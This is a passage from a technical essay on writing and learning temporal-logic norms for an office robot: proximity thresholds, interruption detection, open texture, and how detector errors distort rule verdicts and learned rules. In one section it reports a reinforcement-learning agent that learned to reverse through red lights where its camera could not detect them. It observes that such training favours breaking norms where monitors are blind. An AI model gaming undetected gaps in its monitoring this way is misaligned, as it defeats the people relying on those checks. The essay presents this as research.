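| Approach | Distance at steps 0 to 4 | Robot is slow | Steps that violate R1 if near means under 88 cm | Steps that violate R1 if near means under 147 cm |
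|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180, 140, 110, 80, 120 | from step 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 190, 150, 120, 125, 170 | never | 0 | 2 |
| C | 180, 130, 90, 75, 100 | from step 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 170, 120, 85, 70, 110 | from step 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the smaller threshold, R1 holds in three of the four approaches. With the larger one, it holds only in C. In B the robot never slows down, but it still keeps the rule at 88 cm because it never gets near anybody.

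The threshold also changes what a learner would conclude from these recordings. With a threshold of 88 cm, the robot was slow at three of the four steps labeled "near". With 147 cm, it was slow at nine of fourteen, which is weaker evidence that anyone was following R1.

R1 depends on only one number from each recording, the smallest distance at which the robot was still moving fast. This is 140 cm for A, 120 for B, 180 for C and 85 for D. A recording violates R1 exactly when the threshold is larger than that number. If onlookers objected only to D, any threshold above 85 and up to 120 cm reproduces their verdicts, so the designers can start "near" at either 90 or 115. If the onlookers also objected to B, the threshold has to be above 120 and at most 140 cm, so both 88 and 147 are wrong.

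### Overlapping speech and interruptions

R2 can be rewritten as G ¬(talking ∧ speak), which forbids any overlap between the robot's voice and a conversation. A norm against interrupting is narrower. The designers could add a proposition "interrupting" and write G ¬interrupting, but then they need a test for when it is true.

People talk at the same time for many reasons. Listeners say "mm-hm" or "right" to show that they are following, which linguists call a backchannel. They finish each other's sentences. Someone may also interrupt to shout that the floor is wet, and nobody would mind. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TurnBench*, recorded 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors and had three annotators label each stretch of speech. The majority labels include 7,917 backchannels but only 1,151 interruptions in which the listener took over the turn to speak.

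Some interruptions involve no overlapping speech. Bradford, Krishnaswamy and Blanchard (2025), in *The Impact of Background Speech on Interruption Detection in Collaborative Groups*, used recordings of ten groups of three people solving a puzzle with blocks and a scale. Annotators marked 378 interruptions, 103 of which had no overlapping speech. In one example, a participant says "Yeah, it's…" and pauses, and someone else takes the turn. If the robot's detector for "talking" switches off at every silence, the robot can cut in during such a pause without violating R2. Jiang and colleagues found that half of the pauses within one person's speech last more than 0.51 seconds, so "talking" should stay true for at least about a second after the last word.

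Annotators agree fairly well on these labels. Jiang and colleagues' annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure covers all categories in every tenth of a second, including long stretches of ordinary speech that are easy to label. When the annotators disagreed, it was mostly about whether an overlapping remark had changed whose turn it was, rather than about timing. In *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (2026), a human reviewer listened to 60 clips without seeing the labels a model had given them, and agreed with 49. The reviewer confirmed 19 of 20 backchannels but only 14 of 20 cooperative contributions, and classed four of the other six as interruptions. A second reviewer might have classed the clips differently.

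The published definitions differ too. For Jiang and colleagues, an interruption has to succeed in taking the floor. *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) requires a new communicative intent that warrants the other speaker's yielding. A person who tries to cut in and gives up after two words has interrupted under the second definition but not under the first. A warning about a spill is an interruption under the second definition, and also under the first if the others stop talking. Under either definition, the designers still need "hazard" to permit the warning.

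### One detector or a combination

*TurnBench* allows a fairly direct comparison between the test "talking and speak at once" and a dedicated detector. Its simplest baseline reports an interruption whenever the listener makes a sound during the other person's turn. The best detector within the benchmark's limit on false alarms is VAP, a neural network that predicts who will be speaking in the next few moments.

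| | Overlap test | VAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions found | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Share of backchannels and noises wrongly reported | 44.5% | 10.7% |
| Median delay | 0.12 s | 0.99 s |

The corpus has 1,151 interruptions and 17,511 backchannels and noises, so even the lower false-alarm rate produces many false reports. At these rates, about 13 percent of the overlap test's reports and about 37 percent of VAP's would be real interruptions. The benchmark also leaves out interruptions on which the annotators had no majority and failed attempts to take the floor, so either test would probably do worse on a full conversation.

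The delay is hard to avoid, because an interruption and a backchannel sound alike when they begin. Whether somebody took the floor depends on what happens next, and the interrupted speaker typically carries on for another 1.5 seconds. A labeling function that uses only the present state therefore cannot compute "interrupting" as Jiang and colleagues define it. Designers labeling old recordings for a learner can look ahead in the audio. A robot deciding whether to speak can't, although it can check whether it is about to say "mm-hm" or start a long announcement.

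Background voices hurt the overlap test most. In clean recordings, Bradford and colleagues found that the overlap test and a classifier trained on words and sound both had an F1 score of 0.819 (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). With all ten groups talking at once, the overlap test fell to 0.524, about what random guessing would achieve, and the classifier fell to 0.751. An open-plan office is closer to the ten groups than to the clean recordings. The comparison between the two methods is approximate because they divided the speech into segments differently.

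Better detection comes at a price in readability. Anyone can look at G ¬(talking ∧ speak) and object that it forbids the robot to say "mm-hm". The designers could answer with a proposition "ack" (the robot is giving a brief acknowledgment) and the rule

G((talking ∧ speak) → (ack ∨ hazard))

which still shows every exception. G ¬interrupting shows none of them. Whoever labeled the training recordings has already decided whether finishing a colleague's sentence is rude, and to dispute that decision one would have to go through the recordings. A dedicated detector may also need new settings for new material. In *F-Actor* (2026), the standard thresholds for detecting interruptions often misclassified them on a different set of conversations, and the researchers had to search for new ones.

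While the office robot is running, the combination seems the better choice, since false alarms only make the robot quieter than necessary, and "hazard" covers the case where silence is dangerous. For labeling recordings of people, the dedicated detector is probably worth the extra effort, because people often say "mm-hm" while someone else is talking.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in "Verifiability" (1945) that for most words about the world, no amount of care can produce a definition that never needs revising. We know what a cat is, but we wouldn't know whether to call something a cat if it grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after it had certainly died. Designers can make a vague word more precise, for example by defining "near" as within a set number of centimeters, but this settles only the kinds of cases they had in mind. Waismann called the possibility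 of unforeseen kinds of cases "open texture."

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. In "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals" (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why legislators cannot settle all such questions in advance. They don't know which combinations of facts will come up, and because they haven't thought of those combinations, they haven't decided how they want to handle them. Lon Fuller, who replied to Hart in 1958, thought even the clear cases were less clear than Hart supposed. He imagined veterans who want to mount a working army truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to keep it out.

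Robotic arms that a person wears are already a case of this kind for "near". *SRL Proxemics* (2026) points out that the distance between robot and body is no longer an adequate measure of proximity for them. That distance is always about zero, so under R1 the arms could never move fast. A designer who chose 88 cm for approaching robots had not made an error about wearable ones, because the question hadn't come up.

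An engineer can reply that the rule only needs a definition that is good enough where the robot will work, not one that covers every possible case. If every threshold between 85 and 120 cm gives the right verdicts in this office, the gigantic cat is no reason to delay the project. This reply is sound within limits, but it commits the designers to some work.

They have to state the range of use in checkable terms, such as "a wheeled robot with its arms down, moving at up to 0.5 m/s among adults". They also need test cases from across that range. Gao and colleagues tested only approaches from the front, and extrapolated the sides and back of the personal space in their diagrams from an older model. The definition also has to be good enough for every rule that uses it. A second rule might tell the robot to greet people only when they are near. With the 90 cm threshold that works for R1, the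 robot would then ignore a visitor standing at the usual distance for a conversation. The robot also needs a way to detect that it has left the range, which is a separate problem.

Waismann could point out that "adult" and "wheeled" have open texture too. But the designers can draw the range narrowly and keep the robot out of doubtful cases, though they will then use it less. I think this works better for "near" than for "interrupting". The designers can easily restrict the size of the room or the speed of the robot, but they can't keep jokes, quarrels and emergencies out of an office with people in it.

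### Fixed, learned and context-dependent thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to explain and check, since anyone with a tape measure can measure whether the robot applied it correctly. But it ignores everything else that affects people's comfort. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a planner used 88 cm regardless of the robot's posture, the robot could approach to 110 cm with its arms stretched out, where about 36 percent of people would already have stopped it.

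Designers can also learn the threshold from data. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, puts the measurement into the formula, as in G(distance < 88 → speed < 0.5). In the parametric version the numbers are left open:

G(distance < d → speed < v)

An algorithm then looks for values of d and v that fit the records. "Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties" (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem. Raising d or lowering v can only make this rule stricter, so the algorithm doesn't have to try every pair. Often many pairs fit equally well, some with a stricter limit on distance and others with a stricter limit on speed.

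If the records contain only good behavior, they don't determine a threshold. Suppose A, B and C are good demonstrations and the speed limit is fixed. Every d up to 120 cm fits them, including d = 0, which makes the rule empty. The natural choice is the largest value that all the demonstrations satisfy, but a single careless record can lower it a lot. If D is included with the good demonstrations, the threshold drops from 120 cm to 85 cm.

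*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) addresses this problem using records of human driving. The method learns both the thresholds and how to combine 83 predefined propositions into rules. Training keeps tightening the thresholds, but the need to fit the demonstrations keeps them from becoming too strict. Without the tightening, the method learned only trivial rules like "if true, then true". With it, the learned limit for comfortable forward acceleration was 1.1, compared with 1.23 in a user study. For acceleration to the right, the averages were also close (0.95 and 0.98), but the learned value had a standard deviation of 0.51 over five training runs. Xiong and colleagues attribute this variation to differences between places such as Boston and Las Vegas. But if all five runs used the same data, they had the same mix of cities, so part of the variation probably comes from the training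 itself.

A threshold learned this way describes what people do, which may not be what they or others want. Drivers may brake harder than their passengers like, and office workers may squeeze past each other in a narrow corridor because they have no choice.

Another option is to let the threshold depend on context. In the calculation by Gao and colleagues, a robot that stopped at 147 cm, lowered its arms and then went on to 110 cm reached its goal without coming so close that more than about 20 percent of people would have stopped it. However, each context needs its own data. Four postures, two speeds and three kinds of relationship make 24 thresholds, and the robot has to recognize which one applies. It can detect the position of its own arms, but it may not be able to distinguish a stranger from a colleague. The meaning of "near" in R1 also changes with the context, so a person reading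 the rule needs the table of thresholds as well.

Sometimes a better measurement can replace several thresholds. A robot 88 cm from a person who is standing still would reach them in 2.2 seconds at 0.4 m/s and in about 0.3 seconds at 2.8 m/s. A single limit in seconds covers both speeds. On its own, however, it would miss a robot parked 20 cm from somebody's face, because that robot isn't moving toward them.

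### Degrees of truth and "unknown"

A detector can return a number instead of true or false. Xiong and colleagues use a scale from −1 (clearly false) to 1 (clearly true), with 0 as the border between false and true. Negation reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and G takes the smallest value over all steps. "If … then" takes the larger of the negated trigger's value and the consequence's value.

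Let the value of "near" be (100 − distance)/100, with the distance in centimeters, and let "slow" be either 1 or −1. In approach A, the robot is fast at 180 and 140 cm, where "near" is −0.8 and −0.4, so near → slow is 0.8 and 0.4. At the other steps the robot is slow and the value is 1. The smallest of these, 0.4, is the value of R1. The same calculation gives 0.2 for B, 0.8 for C and −0.15 for D. The designers can now see that B only narrowly kept the rule, and a learner can adjust the threshold gradually, because a small change in it makes a small change in the score.

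The numbers can mislead when a rule mixes different kinds of measurement. If "talking" comes from a classifier that is 70 percent sure, taking the smaller of its value and the value of "near" means comparing a probability with a length. Xiong and colleagues describe the size of a value as a degree of confidence, but that doesn't hold in every borderline case. A person 99 cm away is barely near, yet the robot may be certain of the distance.

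A third truth value, "unknown", is cruder but in some ways better represents the designers' uncertainty. They could say that "near" is true below 88 cm, false from 147 cm upward, and unknown in between. Under the logician Stephen Kleene's rules, a compound statement is true or false only if its known parts determine its value. When "near" is unknown, near → slow is therefore true if the robot is slow and unknown if it is fast. G is false if any step is false, and otherwise unknown if any step is unknown. R1 is then true for C, false for D, and unknown for A and B, the two approaches on which the thresholds disagreed.

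One drawback is that the learners described so far require each proposition to be either true or false, so the designers would have to drop records like A and B, guess their values, or change the algorithm. If the band of unknown values is wide, most of the data may fall in it. Kleene's rules also lose some information, since "near or not near" comes out as unknown whenever "near" does.

It helps to record why a value is unknown. If a pillar blocked the camera, a second camera may supply the answer. If the robot is standing 50 cm from someone on the other side of a glass wall, it can measure the distance, but people have to decide whether that counts as near.

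## Measuring detector errors and what they do to a rule

Once the designers choose a test for "near", they still need to know how often the robot's detector gets it wrong and how much the mistakes matter for R1. They can ask people to label a sample of recorded steps without seeing the detector's output, then compare their labels with the detector's.

The people doing this need clear instructions. If they measure the distance and apply the designers' threshold, the comparison tests only the detector. If they instead judge for themselves whether the person is near, it also tests the threshold.

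### A table for each proposition

Suppose a person is near in 5 percent of steps. The detector catches 90 percent of those steps, and it raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the others. The counts for 10,000 steps are as follows.

| | Detector reports "near" | Detector does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is near | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Nobody is near | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |

Such a table is a confusion matrix. The detector's recall is the share of true cases that it finds, here 450/500 or 90 percent. Its precision is the share of its reports that are right, here 450/925 or 49 percent. So slightly more than half the times the robot slows down, there is nobody to slow down for. The detector is right in 94.75 percent of all steps, but a detector that never reported anybody would be right in 95 percent.

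Precision is low because steps without a person nearby are 19 times as common as steps with one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false reports. In a busy lobby where somebody is nearby half of the time, the same detector would have a precision of 95 percent. At night, with somebody nearby in one step out of 200, its precision would be 8 percent. Designers therefore have to recalculate precision when they use the detector in another building.

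Published figures also need adjusting for how common hazards are where the robot will work. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) compares a robot's hazard detector with human judgments of 196 images. The detector found 82 of 97 hazards and raised false alarms on 20 of 99 harmless scenes, so 80 percent of its alarms were right. About half of the images showed hazards. If only 5 percent of the scenes in an office did, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 18 percent of its alarms would be right.

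Few teams will label 10,000 steps by hand. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 50 steps with a person near. If the detector found 45 of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. That range assumes the 50 steps are independent tests. If they come from three people walking past, the designers have something closer to three tests. They can stage more approaches to measure recall, as long as they estimate the base rate, 5 percent here, only from ordinary recordings.

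They also need a separate table for each context in which the detector might behave differently, such as when a corridor is dark or a person is using a wheelchair. Suppose the "talking" detector catches 95 percent of spoken conversations and no signed ones, and 2 percent of conversations in the building are signed. Its overall recall is 93 percent, and someone who saw only that number would not know that the robot talks over deaf colleagues whenever they sign.

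### From detector errors to rule errors

The same kind of error can make one rule too strict and another too lax. The table below uses R1 and the version of R2 with an exception for hazards, G((talking ∧ ¬hazard) → ¬speak).

| Proposition | If the detector misses it | If the detector raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| near | The robot may pass a person at full speed | The robot slows down for nobody |
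| talking | The robot may talk over a conversation | The robot keeps quiet for no reason |
| hazard | The robot keeps quiet while people walk into a spill | The robot may interrupt people with the lunch menu |

A false alarm for "near" or "talking" makes the rule stricter because these words switch a restriction on, but a false alarm for "hazard" makes it laxer because that word is negated and switches the restriction off. At the published hazard detector's error rates, the robot would be free to interrupt in about 20 percent of harmless scenes and would keep quiet in about 15 percent of dangerous ones.

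Recall also gives every miss the same weight. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) makes this objection about self-driving cars. A system that detects two of four vehicles has a recall of 50 percent whether it misses the distant ones or the ones right in front of it. The paper proposes separate recall figures for objects of different risk. For R1, the designers could separate the 50 missed steps by the robot's speed. If the robot was already moving slowly in 40 of them, only the other 10 broke the rule.

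Evaluating each rule twice on the same recordings, once with the hand labels and once with the detector's, shows how detector errors affect it. Where the results differ, the detector has either hidden a real violation or produced a false one.

### Why "always" and "eventually" fail in opposite ways

A rule covers a whole episode, so a detector with a low error rate at each step can still get the verdict on the rule wrong most of the time. Suppose the robot drives at normal speed across an empty floor for 200 steps, which takes 20 seconds at ten labels per second. Nobody is there, so R1 is true. One false "near" is enough to make it look violated. If the false-alarm rate is 1 percent and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

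1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

To keep that chance below 5 percent, the designers would need a detector that raises a false alarm in no more than about one step in 3,900.

G joins all the steps of an episode with "and", while F joins them with "or". For a robot that guides visitors, "G near" means that it is near somebody at every step, and "F near" means that it is near somebody at one or more steps. One missed "near" is therefore enough to make "G near" look false when it is true, and one false alarm is enough to make "F near" look true when it is false. The opposite errors do much less harm. If a visitor is near for ten steps and the detector independently misses each with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that it misses all ten, and so makes "F near" look false, is one in ten billion.

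So when errors are frequent and independent, rules that begin with G tend to look broken even when people kept them, and rules that begin with F tend to look fulfilled even when nobody fulfilled them. The rest of the formula determines whether a miss or a false alarm causes the wrong verdict. R1 begins with G and has "near" in its trigger, so a false alarm on "near" can make R1 look violated, but a miss can't.

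### When the errors aren't independent

The 87 percent figure holds only if the detector's errors are independent from step to step. In real detectors they rarely are, because a coat stand that looks like a person at one step will look like one at the next step too. In the extreme case, the detector is either wrong at all 200 steps or right at all of them. With a 1 percent error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is then only 1 percent.

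The average number of false alarms per episode is two in both cases. Independent errors are spread over most episodes, while fully correlated errors all occur in one episode in a hundred, which has 200 of them. Most detectors will fall between these extremes. Suppose the overall rate is still 1 percent, but each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another at the next step. The chance of at least one false alarm in 200 steps is then about 19 percent.

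The confusion matrix is the same in all three cases, so the designers can't read the correlation from it. They have to label continuous stretches of recording instead of scattered frames and compare the error rate just after an error with the overall rate.

Correlation also determines whether smoothing helps. The designers could require three "near" reports in a row before the robot reacts. If errors are independent, this would cut the chance of a false reaction over 200 steps from 87 percent to about 0.02 percent. But a coat stand that repeatedly triggers "near" reports would still cause a false reaction, only a fifth of a second later. The robot would also react later to real people.

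### From a confusion matrix to the probability of keeping a rule

These calculations were easy because the robot's behavior was fixed in advance. Usually, a wrong label changes what the robot does next, and therefore its situation when the next label arrives. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a method for this case.

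Their example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of sidewalk next to cell 57. The sidewalk has a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing on it. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop at cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there. It must never stop before cell 56. At every step the car classifies what is on the sidewalk and treats the answer as correct. It slows down for an object, speeds up for an empty sidewalk, and prepares to stop for a pedestrian. Its speed can change by at most one unit per step.

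The method starts by fixing the truth, for instance that there is a pedestrian. For each position and speed of the car, and each label the classifier might produce, the algorithm looks up what the controller would do. It gives that move the probability of the label, which it takes from the confusion matrix. If several labels lead to the same move, it adds their probabilities:

P(s → s′) = Σ C(y, x), summed over all labels y for which the controller moves the car from s to s′

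Here x is what is really on the sidewalk, and C(y, x) is the probability that the classifier labels x as y. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which each state has fixed probabilities for the next state. A standard program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the LTL formula.

A reader can check one case by hand. In the main confusion matrix, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15 and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 has to brake at every one of ten steps to stop in time. In the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down. In the last step, only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of stopping is therefore

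(12/15)^9 × 10/15 ≈ 0.09

(The paper prints 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) If the car's top speed is 1, only the label at the last step matters, and by the same reasoning the probability is 67 percent. Both cases use the same classifier, so nobody could have predicted the difference from its precision and recall.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier. With higher recall and lower precision for pedestrians, the car was more likely to stop when required to, but less likely to drive on when it had to. They conclude that maximizing either measure can't satisfy all the rules at once. The designers of the office robot also have to choose between recall and precision in detecting a "hazard".

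The method assumes that nothing on the sidewalk moves or reacts to the car, that the only errors are wrong classifications, and that one confusion matrix applies at every distance. It also assumes that errors are independent, since the chain draws a new label at each step. If the classifier instead gave the same label throughout the approach, the fast car in the example would stop with a probability of 67 percent instead of 9.

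Here, assuming independent errors makes the system look worse than it would be with persistent errors, but the same assumption can also make a system look better. Suppose a person is near the office robot for five steps, the detector catches 90 percent of such steps, and the robot slows down only at steps labeled "near". If errors are independent, the robot keeps R1 throughout with probability 0.9^5, or 59 percent. The designers could make it stay slow for one second after each "near" label. Then only a miss at the first step would break the rule, so the probability would rise to 90 percent. The chance of missing the person at all five steps would be one in 100,000. But if the detector misses one person in ten from beginning to end, the robot passes one person in ten at full speed, with or without the extra second.

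### Counting the same evidence again

Correlated errors can do more harm when a robot combines its labels into a running estimate and learns to act on it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, using reward machines, whose states record what has happened so far. A robot with unreliable labels can't be sure which state the machine is in, so it has to keep an estimate, which they call a belief.

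Li and colleagues compare three ways to compute the belief:

- Naive: take the most likely label at each step as true and update the machine accordingly.
- Independent Belief Updating (IBU): keep a probability for each state of the machine, and update it at each step as if the errors at different steps were independent.
- Temporal Dependency Modelling (TDM): estimate the state of the machine directly from the whole history of observations.

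In their running example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't distinguish gold from iron pyrite. For each cell it has only a fixed probability that the cell contains gold. At one cell this is 0.3. When the robot digs there once, IBU sets the belief that it has gold to 0.3. When it digs there again, IBU adds 30 percent of the remaining 0.7 and arrives at 0.51. After k digs the belief is

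1 − 0.7^k

which is 97 percent after ten digs. The formula is the same as the one for false alarms over 200 steps, and it goes wrong for the same reason. Either the cell contains gold or it doesn't, so digging again provides no new evidence, and the belief ought to stay at 0.3.

The researchers then trained agents by reinforcement learning in this world and three others. The true labels determined the reward, but the agents saw only the estimates.

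| World | Agent with Naive | Agent with IBU | Agent with TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cell | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |
| Colour matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

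In the traffic-light world, the agent has to fetch a package and bring it home, and there is a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its only camera faces forward, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the intersection. Since the light is red less than half of the time, the Naive method always registers no violation, and the agent learned to drive through backwards because that was faster. IBU keeps the probability of a violation in the belief, and the agent learned to wait when using it.

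The ranking reversed in the kitchen. The agent starts outside and must make sure the dishes, stove and trash are taken care of before it leaves. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done already, but the agent has to go in to find out. IBU treats every step spent outside as a new one-third chance, so its belief that a given chore is done climbs as 1 − (2/3)^t, reaching 98 percent after ten steps. The agent wandered outside until it believed the kitchen was clean, and never did the chores. The Naive method did well here through a lucky mistake. Since one third is less than one half, it assumed that every chore still needed doing, so the agent went in and looked.

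More training data for the detectors wouldn't have prevented these failures. In both worlds, Li and colleagues kept training the detectors on the agents' own experience, and no detector can identify the color of a light that the camera doesn't show. The reversing agent also shows how a confusion matrix measured on a hand-labeled sample before training can be out of date once the robot has learned. Reinforcement learning favors behavior that earns reward, and violating a norm where the detector can't detect it may earn a lot. The designers should therefore repeat the measurement on what the robot actually does.

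IBU also can't use a new observation to revise its belief about the past. Suppose the belief that something has happened is 50 percent, and the next observation proves that it never happened. The belief should now be zero, but if the reward machine has no transition from "has happened" to "has not happened", IBU can't lower it. Li and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no detector, however good, can make IBU correct in every partially observable world. TDM doesn't have this limitation, because it computes a new estimate from the whole history each time.

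### The remedy and its price

In the gold mine, the remedy was simply to update the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. Earlier work on small grid worlds used similar rules. Such rules don't carry over to camera images, because two views of the same coat stand are never quite identical and somebody would have to specify which views count as the same evidence.

For the other worlds, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network (which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory) to predict the state of the reward machine. They trained it on 2,000 episodes per world of an agent acting at random, labelled with the true propositions and machine state. The data came to 103,000 steps for the traffic light and 3.7 million for colour matching.

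Averaged over eight training runs, agents with TDM learned about as fast and performed about as well as an agent that could see the true labels. A standard agent with memory but no access to the reward machine made little progress in any of the worlds. TDM also predicted the machine's state more accurately than Naive and IBU did on 100 test episodes per world.

The colour-matching world is the most like the office. A robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour, and a pillar counts as reached when the car is within a certain distance. Naive and IBU estimated the state poorly when the car moved at random, because the car was often close to that threshold. But the agents that learned with them still succeeded, probably because they could drive right up to the pillar to be sure they had reached it. The office robot could handle uncertainty about "near" by keeping well away from people.

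TDM needs the true labels during training, which the designers lack. A simulator can supply them automatically, but in an office somebody would have to label every step of thousands of episodes by hand. The trained network also predicts the state of one particular machine, so changing the rule requires retraining. Li and colleagues add that some transitions may be too rare to learn from the available data. Norms about emergencies are an example.

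Pretrained models can reduce the labeling work. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the color of the agent's grid cell in the traffic-light world, and its answers were nearly as useful for Naive and IBU as those of a detector trained on true labels. But GPT-4o supplies only single labels, so the designers still have to decide how to combine them.

Later work extends the problem to agents that aren't given a reward machine. Parac and colleagues treat each sensor report as evidence and compute the probability that the event occurred, much like the base-rate calculation that turned 90 percent into 49. Their agent learns a reward machine from these uncertain histories, and learns a new one whenever an episode probably doesn't fit the current one. In simulation, it did about as well as agents given a hand-written machine.

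### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

A detector can also be a person. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

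The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. There was no collision.

Waymo's software isn't known to use learned temporal-logic rules, so the case isn't evidence about norm learning. But the question has the form of a proposition, and the human assistant's answer served as its label. The car had already stopped, as the law required, and drove on after the assistant gave the wrong answer about whether the law applied. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered "No" and has not yet determined a probable cause.

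An earlier series of violations had a different cause. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on too early. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that Waymo deployed widely in September had changed how the cars predicted what others were about to do. The new software sometimes misclassified a stopped car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moving out of the way took precedence over waiting. So a false alarm about one condition led the cars to break a rule about another. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it had installed a correction in all the cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the incident in January.

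Such errors can be rare and still recur. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened its first evaluation in October 2025, it thought similar incidents had likely already happened, partly because the cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo has said that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week and do so more safely than human drivers, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At 3,000 encounters a week, an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about three violations a week. The true error rate is not public. Waymo met the Austin school district in December to review data on different light patterns and conditions, as Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*. Data of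 that kind would be needed to build a confusion matrix for each context.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both the recall query and the NTSB investigation are still open.

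Asking a person is a common fallback when a robot is unsure, but the designers should measure the person's errors as they would a camera's. Suppose a car's detector gives a 90 percent probability that a bus has its signals on, and remote assistants who are asked whether the signals are on answer wrongly 2 percent of the time. After a "No", the odds of 9 to 1 are multiplied by 0.02/0.98, which leaves a probability of about 16 percent that the signals are on. A car that acted on this probability, rather than on the answer alone, would stay where it was and ask again. If the assistant and the detector both depend on the same blurred picture, their errors are correlated, and the correct probability can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

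## Learning rules from mislabeled records of behavior

Detector errors can make a robot misapply a rule that designers wrote by hand, but they don't change the formula. When the robot learns its rules, the errors can change the formula too, because the learner receives only the labels.

Suppose human operators drive the office robot for 10,000 steps and obey R1 perfectly, slowing down whenever a person is near. When nobody is near, they choose their speed freely and drive slowly a fifth of the time. The detector has the error rates from the confusion matrix above (90 percent recall and 5 percent false alarms).

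| | Robot slow | Robot fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector reports "near", and a person is near | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Detector reports "near", but nobody is near | 95 | 380 | 475 |
| Detector misses a person who is near | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Detector reports nothing, and nobody is near | 1,805 | 7,220 | 9,025 |

The detector reports "near" at 925 steps, and the robot is fast at 380 of them. So 41 percent of the steps at which R1 seems to apply look like breaches, although nobody broke the rule.

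An exact learner, which accepts only formulas that fit every record, rejects R1 at the first of these 380 steps. A tolerant learner may keep it. Kasenberg and Scheutz compare the violations in the records with those of an agent that acts at random. If that agent is slow half the time, then with correct labels it breaks R1 at about 250 steps, while the operators never do. With the detector's labels, the agent appears to break R1 at about 462 steps and the operators at 380. These counts ignore the discount factor. R1 still scores better than no rule, but the gap between the agent and the operators has shrunk by two thirds, so another formula may score higher.

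One candidate is a weaker rule that applies only when "near" holds twice in a row:

G((near ∧ X near) → X slow)

If the false alarms occur at random, two rarely occur together, so this rule has only about 20 apparent breaches. But it lets the robot stay fast at the first step of every encounter.

The learner may also replace R1 with a different rule. Suppose all the false alarms come from a coat stand in the lobby, and the vocabulary includes "lobby". The rule G((near ∧ ¬lobby) → slow) then fits every record, but it permits the robot to rush past real people in the lobby. A person reviewing the rule might well accept it, since it is plausible that people in a lobby care less about a passing robot.

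### Random and systematic errors

If a detector errs at a fixed rate regardless of what else is happening, the real pattern still shows in the totals. The robot was slow at 59 percent of the steps labeled "near" and at 20 percent of the others, so the operators evidently responded to something the label partly captures.

Designers who know the error rates expect about 475 of the 925 reports to be false. They also know from the other steps that operators drive fast about 80 percent of the time when nobody is around. If operators always obeyed R1, there should therefore be about 380 apparent breaches, which is the number in the records. More data would make this comparison more precise.

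This doesn't work for errors that always affect the same kind of situation. Suppose the detector misses every person in a wheelchair and nobody else, and wheelchair users account for a tenth of the steps with a person near. The confusion matrix is the same as before, with 450 of the 500 steps with a person near caught and 50 missed. The operators slowed down at all 50, but the labels for those steps don't contain "near", so they can't be distinguished from the others among the 1,855 steps at which the robot was slow for no recorded reason.

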